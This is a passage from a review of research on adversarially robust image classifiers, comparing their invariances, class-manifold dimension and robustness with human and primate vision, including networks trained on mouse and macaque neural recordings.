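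None of those networks were adversarially trained. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that adversarial training can make the problem worse. For an image *x*, let ε\*(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different category. If the training budget is larger than ε\*(*x*), a network that meets the training objective around *x* must misclassify the changed image. If the budget is smaller, the network may still react to larger changes that people ignore.

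Any single perturbation budget leaves a model either too sensitive to changes people can't see or too insensitive to changes that alter the object, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look. In one ImageNet example, a change with an L2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether limited changes to MNIST images could change the digit people see. For each of 100 digits, they found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original toward it within a fixed budget. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With an L∞ budget of 0.4 on the 0–1 scale, 37% of the automatic changes succeeded, compared with 88% of the changes one researcher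 drew by hand. When the budget instead limited the number of altered pixels, 55% of attempts succeeded, and the successful ones altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

The table shows how often three networks gave the new label that people gave, counting only the successful changes.

| Change to the digit | Standard network | Trained at L∞ 0.3 | Trained at L2 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (about 26) | 80% | 56% | 27% |
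| L∞, up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| L∞, up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

The robust networks did worse than the standard one in every row, and agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. The 0% figure comes from a small set of images, but it is expected in theory because those changes lie within that network's training budget. More surprisingly, even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the standard one on much larger changes. The unwanted invariance therefore extends beyond the training budget, although resistance to ordinary attacks mostly ends there.

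Another network was mathematically proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically changed digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time and matched people's labels 63% of the time, about what a network that never changed its answer would score. On 50 digits changed by hand, it matched people only 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes that no change within the 0.4 limit alters a digit's true label.

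A network can be too stable and still score well on the test set if the dataset contains accidental regularities. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to the digit 8, and an L∞ change of 0.4 barely affects that number. Tramèr and colleagues randomly shifted and rotated the training images to weaken such clues. This improved agreement with people, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less than the standard network did.

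These budgets are far larger than those for photographs. A change of 0.4 is 102 brightness steps, compared with 4 in the usual ImageNet setting, where few changes within the budget could turn one object into another. Excessive invariance within the budget is therefore unlikely to explain why the ImageNet classifiers disagree with people. It is more of a risk when training at much higher budgets, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that some CIFAR-10 networks trained at 32/255 are already too invariant.

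Differences in method could explain why Tramèr and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with the metamer experiments, in which adversarial training made a network's invariances more like people's. The metamer experiments matched the activations of whole layers and put no limit on how much the image could change, whereas Tramèr and colleagues limited the changes and looked only at the network's final answer. A robust network's internal activations can reflect the change from a 3 to a 5 even if its final answer is still 3.

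### How much of image space a model gives to one class

Controversial stimuli and invariance attacks reveal individual images that a model puts in the wrong category. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore and colleagues estimate the size of the whole set of images that a model confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the model's *perceptual manifold* for the class *c*, and in most of their experiments define it as all images with *p*(*c* | *x*) > 0.9.

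To sample the set, they start from random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, and stop once it passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The *participation ratio* uses the variances λ<sub>*j*</sub> of the samples' principal components:

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Three components with equal variance give a value of 3. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the value is 1.44/1.02, or about 1.4, because most of the variance lies along one direction.

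The other method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a *d*-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest with probability 2<sup>−*d*</sup>. This is true for half the points on a line but only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. For high-dimensional sets, even a million samples are too few, so the method gives a lower bound.

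| CIFAR-10 images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images a standard network accepts | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images the most robust networks accept | about 250 | at least 150 |

Across 18 networks, the dimension of the set of images assigned to a category fell as robust accuracy rose. Salvatore and colleagues explain the link geometrically. If a set extends in *d* of the *D* available directions, the other directions add about (*D* − *d*)/6 to the expected squared distance between the set and a random image. With *D* = 3,072, this is about 510 for a 10-dimensional set and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. If the images a network labels "cat" extend in nearly every direction, any image is therefore close to one of them, and a small perturbation is enough to reach it.

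Their measurements fit this account, since the search had to move further from the starting noise to reach lower-dimensional sets. But this relationship is partly a result of the sampling method. If a tiny step from random noise is enough to reach a set, the samples will be almost as varied as the noise, and their estimated dimension will be close to the maximum.

The 0.9 threshold is also stricter for robust networks. They are typically 60–70% confident about real photographs, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. The threshold therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's set, which may make the set's dimension look smaller than it would at a threshold matched to the network's usual confidence.

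Even so, measured by the participation ratio, the most robust networks' sets have about 25 times as many dimensions as the photographs. The dataset lacks drawings and cartoons, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50's sets fill over 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, while photographs fill about 20. More robust networks again have lower-dimensional sets.

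The samples give a more direct comparison with human vision. Samples from a CIFAR-10 network with 43% robust accuracy looked like noise for every class. Samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy included a recognizable horse, dog and deer, all from classes with participation ratios of 80 to 140. Most samples from even the most robust networks still looked like noise, which may be why Golan and colleagues' search through pixels often produced unrecognizable images when it looked for images that two robust networks would classify differently.

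## Whether robustness is the cause, and other ways to reach human alignment

Adversarial training makes networks robust, and on several tests it also makes them more like people or monkeys. This doesn't show that robustness causes the resemblance, because the training changes a network in many ways at once.

Robustness and human-like features might be linked in at least three ways. Robustness might produce human-like features, because a network that has to ignore tiny changes can only keep the features that survive them, and those may be the ones people use. Human-like features might instead make a network robust as a side effect. Or adversarial training might change some other property that produces both, such as how smoothly the network responds or how much it relies on fine detail.

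The two-feature network from the steering experiments shows why comparing trained networks can't establish whether robustness causes human alignment. It weights broad shape by 1 and fine texture by 3. Adversarial training would reduce the texture weight, because an attacker exploits texture. Training the network to copy a neuron that responds only to shape would also reduce it, as would blurring the training images to remove the texture. All three methods would push the weights toward 1 for shape and 0 for texture, so robustness and reliance on shape would appear together whichever explanation was right. To separate the explanations, researchers have to change one property and see whether the other changes too.

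| Explanation | What to change | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness produces human-like features | Make networks robust, by any method | They resemble people more, and equally robust networks do so equally |
| Human-like features produce robustness | Train networks on brain recordings or human judgments, without attacks | They become more robust, especially where the match is best |
| Another property produces both | Change that property directly | Robustness and resemblance rise together |

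More than one of these could be true, and the answer could differ between tests.

### Making networks robust

Adversarial training is an experiment of the kind in the first row. Comparisons of the same architecture with and without it show that the training causes better V1 prediction, more recognizable metamers and finer control of IT neurons. Prince and colleagues suggest that the training may push networks toward features that matter to the brain. It is less clear whether robustness itself causes these improvements.

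If robustness caused the resemblance to human and primate vision, more robust models should show more resemblance, but often they don't. In Kong and colleagues' tests, V1 predictivity stopped rising at a small perturbation budget. Among the 17 additional models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, the more robust ones did not agree with people significantly more often. Feather and colleagues' two modified AlexNets were about equally robust but differed greatly in how recognizable their metamers were.

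*Adversarial Alignment* (2023) measured how large a perturbation had to be to fool a network, and whether it fell on the pixels people find most useful for recognizing the object, such as those of an animal's face. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, fooling them took larger perturbations, but those perturbations fell less and less on the pixels people use, so greater robustness came with weak points less like a person's.

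Some evidence does favour robustness itself as the cause. Srinivas and colleagues also made networks robust by methods other than adversarial training, and these changed the gradients in much the same way. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a model's scores on certain alignment benchmarks indicate how robust it is. But if robustness and alignment with human vision were linked in general, one would expect most benchmarks to show it.

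### Training on brain recordings

To test the second explanation, researchers train a network to imitate the brain and then attack the network. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, did this with mice, because genetic tools let them record from about 8,000 neurons at once. They recorded from V1 while the mice viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs. Most photographs appeared only once, so the responses were noisy. To reduce the noise, the researchers trained a small network to predict each neuron's response and used its predictions in place of the recordings.

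For every pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the predicted responses of the whole population were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify grey CIFAR-10 images and, at the same time, to reproduce these similarities in its own features:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{CNN}})-\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{neural}})\big]^2$$

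*S*<sup>CNN</sup> and *S*<sup>neural</sup> are the similarities of the two photographs in the network and in the mouse, and α sets the strength of the second term. The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so the same mismatch is penalized more when the images are very similar. The penalty is about 0.10 when the similarity is 0.3 in the network and 0 in the mouse, but about 0.30 when it is 0.8 in the network and 0.5 in the mouse.

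With the strongest random noise tested, the mouse-trained network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. The gain under adversarial attack was much smaller. The table shows the median size of the smallest change that fooled each network. In the shuffled version, the similarities were assigned to the wrong pairs of images. The VGG version used similarities from another artificial network instead of a mouse.

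| Extra training signal | L∞ change | In brightness steps | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| VGG similarities | 0.0028 | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| None, but adversarially trained | 0.029 | 7.4 | not given |

Shuffled similarities carry no information about how a mouse sees a particular pair of images, yet they account for more than half of the L∞ gain. That leaves about a tenth of a brightness step for the mouse's actual representation to explain. The adversarially trained network tolerated perturbations more than eight times as large as the mouse-trained network did. However, Li and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks do much worse against perturbations measured by norms they weren't trained on, while the mouse-based method doesn't target any norm.

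This also may not count as teaching a network human-like features, because the mice saw images only 64 pixels wide and their vision is less sophisticated than a primate's. The network may have learned from the similarities mostly to rely on coarse patterns, in which case the result would fit the third explanation just as well.

A closer test used monkeys and a later visual area. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, recorded from IT in six macaques. They fine-tuned CORnet-S, the network designed to imitate the ventral stream, on object recognition and on similarity to IT together. They measured the similarity by *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which in its simplest form is

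$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}.$$

*K* contains the similarities between all pairs of images in the network, and *L* contains the same for the neurons, with averages subtracted from both. A CKA of 1 means the two sets of similarities are proportional. As with the mice, the network's pattern of similarities has to match the neurons' pattern, but individual units don't have to match individual neurons.

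The researchers varied the training conditions to produce networks that differed in their similarity to IT, and measured that similarity in monkeys whose data they had not used for training. Networks more similar to IT were also more robust and behaved more like people. This is some of the best evidence that human-like features can produce robustness, since nobody trained these networks on attacks or on human answers.

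Dapello and colleagues used attacks with an L∞ budget of 1/1020, a quarter of a brightness step and a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget, so their result provides little evidence about robustness at the level adversarial training aims for. The gains carried over to images with different statistics, but not to kinds of object missing from the IT training data. The network may have learned where IT places a few familiar categories rather than IT's general way of representing objects, since in that case the gains should have extended to new kinds of object. The researchers call for larger sets of recordings, which would help show whether the problem is too little data or the method itself.

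Guo and colleagues found that single IT sites in monkeys were slightly more sensitive to adversarial attacks than the units of robust networks, which further complicates the second explanation. Copying IT neurons perfectly might therefore make a network no more robust than adversarial training does, unless the brain's protection lies in how whole populations of neurons respond. CKA compares populations, so it could in principle detect such protection.

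### Several areas at once, and V1 by hand

Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, asked whether matching three areas works better than matching one. They trained CORnet-Z, a smaller relative of CORnet-S, on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. At the same time, they matched its layers to macaque recordings from 166 neurons in V1, 88 sites in V4 and 168 sites in IT. They compared three losses for the matching:

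- Deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA) passes the network's features and the recordings through small extra networks and maximizes the correlation between the results.
- InfoNCE pulls the network's response to an image toward the monkey's response to the same image and away from its responses to other images.
- VICReg also pulls matching responses together, but it doesn't use other images as negative examples. It keeps the features varied and unrelated to each other instead.

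Jain and colleagues tested the networks on 19 kinds of distortion, such as fog and blur, and trained every version ten times. Matching all three areas with VICReg significantly improved accuracy on four distortions (contrast, saturation, fog and frost), while DCCA did so on none. InfoNCE significantly improved accuracy only on contrast in the detailed results, although Jain and colleagues report two significant gains in the abstract.

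They also shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the images. This lowered performance under all 19 distortions with DCCA and under 9 of them with VICReg, but made no difference with InfoNCE. So at least some of the benefit from VICReg depends on what the monkeys' neurons responded to, while the benefit from InfoNCE apparently doesn't.

This study included no adversarial attacks and no adversarially trained network, so it can't show how well the method protects against attacks. The distortion results do hint that the method's effects differ in kind from those of adversarial training. The clearest gain here was on contrast, the test on which adversarial training hurt ResNet-50 most in Gavrikov and colleagues' comparison. But the networks and images differ too much between the two studies to support a firmer conclusion, and CORnet-Z classifies only about 45% of undistorted CIFAR-100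 images correctly.

VOneNet builds properties of V1 directly into the network instead of training it on neural recordings. Its first stage is a bank of striped filters, with random noise added to imitate neural variability. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) set the filters' fixed weights from measurements of V1 neurons. An ordinary network learns to classify images from this stage's output. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) describe VOneNet as improving both resistance to attacks and accuracy on distorted images.

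They extended the idea backwards to the eye by adding a fixed model of the retina and the relay station between the retina and V1. It adjusts for local brightness and contrast and responds to differences between the centre and surround of each small patch. On distorted versions of small ImageNet pictures, the gains in accuracy relative to an ordinary network were:

| Network | V1 stage | Retina stage | Both |
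|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.3% | 12.7% | 18.1% |
| VGG-16 | 2.8% | 13.7% | 20.7% |

These gains are relative, so an 18.1% gain would raise an accuracy of 20% to 23.6%. Using both stages lowered accuracy on clean images by about 4%, also in relative terms. Adding more of early vision helped more, as the second explanation would predict, but Piper and colleagues didn't test these networks against attacks.

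A V1 front end also doesn't make the rest of the network human-like. Networks with this front end had curved movie paths and less recognizable metamers. Early vision may contribute to robustness without producing the later features that people use to recognize objects.

### Whether fine detail is the common cause

The most popular candidate for a shared cause is reliance on coarse patterns instead of fine detail. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using networks trained with *neural guidance*, which aligns a network's representations with fMRI responses from one area of the human ventral stream. Across the seven areas they used, guidance from later areas made networks more robust than guidance from earlier ones. Real responses also gave more robustness than random or shuffled ones. Both results support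 the second explanation.

The researchers attacked each network and analyzed the successful perturbations to find which spatial frequencies it relied on. When the size of a perturbation is limited, an effective attack concentrates it at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive, so splitting the perturbation into frequency bands shows which bands matter most. They then correlated each band's share of the perturbation with the gain in robustness across ten networks, including controls.

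| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (the band people rely on) | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 could mean that relying on the human band makes a network robust. To test this, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to rely on that band. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the light and dark stripes at every frequency outside the chosen band, which destroys the shapes at those frequencies but keeps the contrast.

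The training made the networks rely more on the human band, as intended, but it also made them less robust, and the stronger version reduced robustness further. Training networks to rely on the lowest frequencies improved robustness only slightly, even though it shifted their frequency use far more than neural guidance had. Combining the two bands gave networks a frequency profile close to that of the guided ones, but left them less robust than networks with ordinary training.

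Most of the new networks were also no closer to human brain responses than ordinary networks were. Strong training toward low frequencies with a mixture of blur widths modestly improved the match in V1 and V4, but by far less than neural guidance did. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency use is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like representations. In other words, a network may use a frequency band because useful features happen to lie there, and training another network to use the same band doesn't determine which features it learns.

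This is strong evidence against the human band as the cause of robustness in these networks, and moderate evidence against low frequencies. It doesn't rule out fine detail as the common cause in adversarially trained networks, because the experiments included no such networks. Shao and colleagues also note that they biased whole networks through their training images, whereas neurons within one brain area prefer different frequencies. But Subramanian and colleagues' results are also evidence against the human band, since their more robust networks tended to have wider frequency bands, further from the human one.

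Smoothness is harder to test as a separate cause because it is so close to robustness. In a linear classifier, a smaller gradient with the same margin is the same thing as greater robustness. Smoothness could be a separate cause only if it meant something broader, such as steady responses over distances much larger than the perturbation budget.

Shao and colleagues favour a different property, the arrangement of categories in a network's representation. If all the images of cats lie close together and a flat boundary separates them from dogs, a small change to a cat image is less likely to move it across the boundary. They cite earlier work in which giving networks only the coarse arrangement found in human brains qualitatively reproduced the robustness gain. But a good arrangement need not match the one in primates. Qian and colleagues found that robust networks separate categories in similar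 ways, while monkeys separate them differently.

### Learning from blur, noise and development

What people see is usually blurrier or noisier than the sharp, evenly lit photographs in ImageNet, because most of the visual field is outside the centre of gaze and dim light adds noise. In their ecological vision hypothesis (2026), the vision scientists Tong and Jang propose that human robustness comes from these ordinary conditions. If so, training a network on blurred and noisy images should have the same effect as training it on worst-case perturbations, without the need to compute an attack.

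Strong noise can match adversarial training at straightening movies, as Toosi and Issa found, but at a much higher cost in clean accuracy.

Blurring the training images has done less for adversarial robustness. When Shao and colleagues filtered out fine detail instead of scrambling it, the networks gained no robustness to attacks. One of their conditions used a mixture of blur widths chosen to reflect human visual experience. Training on natural blur might still make networks more like people on other tests, which would mean that networks can come to resemble people without gaining adversarial robustness.

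Newborns see blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured images, and their vision sharpens over the following months and years. The *developmental visual diet*, a training schedule from 2025, takes a network through similar stages. The resulting networks had a higher shape bias than an adversarially trained one. The comparison is direct, but shape bias has known weaknesses as a measure, and several other methods also beat adversarial training on it.

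In a second direct comparison, the network that Parthasarathy and colleagues built on LCL-V2 had higher error consistency with people than two AlexNets given different kinds of robust training. Neither comparison shows that these networks would also beat robust ones at steering neurons or producing recognizable metamers.

### Learning which parts of an image matter to people

The *neural harmonizer* uses human judgments directly, adding a penalty to the usual classification loss when the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer differ from those that people find diagnostic. If people recognize a dog by its face and the network reacts most to the grass, the penalty pushes the network's sensitivity toward the face.

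*Adversarial Alignment* compared this method with adversarial training. Both methods increased the size of the perturbation needed to fool a network and moved successful perturbations toward the features people use. The harmonized networks kept their ImageNet accuracy, while the adversarially trained ones lost some.

The movement toward human features is less impressive for the harmonizer than for adversarial training, which uses no human data. An attack follows the network's gradient, and the harmonizer trains that gradient to match human judgments. The harmonizer's gain in tolerance to attacks is more informative, because its training did not involve attacks. It is another case of human-like features producing some robustness.

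A test on monkeys avoids this circularity. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that networks have become less accurate at predicting IT responses as their ImageNet accuracy has improved. Adversarial training, more training data, transformers and training without labels all failed to correct the mismatch between the features of networks and those of IT, but the harmonizer corrected it. The harmonizer used no data from the monkeys' neurons, so learning from people where to look also made its features more like those of IT.

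This fits the pattern in earlier sections, where adversarial training helped reliably in V1 but hardly at all in IT prediction. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore pixel changes within a set budget, but this doesn't teach it that a face matters more than grass. A large patch of grass can be just as stable under small perturbations.

### Training that no animal receives

No animal learns to see from images altered to cause it the most errors, so an obvious objection is that a robust network can't be a model of biological vision, however well it scores.

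The usual reply is that a model's features can match the brain's even if its training doesn't. Evolution and childhood experience may have produced similar features in a different way. This seems right but incomplete. Parametric control and metamers test the finished network, so their results stand regardless of how it was trained. Standard networks have the same problem, since infants don't learn from a million labeled photographs.

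But this reply defends robust networks only as descriptions of what adult vision responds to, not as explanations of why it responds that way. It also gives no reason to expect a match beyond the tests already done. If people and robust networks had learned under the same pressures, it would be reasonable to guess that they would agree on new kinds of image. Without shared pressures, that agreement has to be tested, and the controversial images show how badly it can fail.

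A network trained on realistic visual experience that did as well as adversarially trained networks on the same tests would be the better model, but so far training with blur and noise hasn't clearly produced one. Natural experience may contain some other ingredient that matters, such as motion or the need to act. Researchers may also be expecting natural experience to explain too much. Guo and colleagues raised the possibility that human vision is less robust than it appears. If so, training on realistic experience wouldn't need to produce the robustness that adversarial training does.
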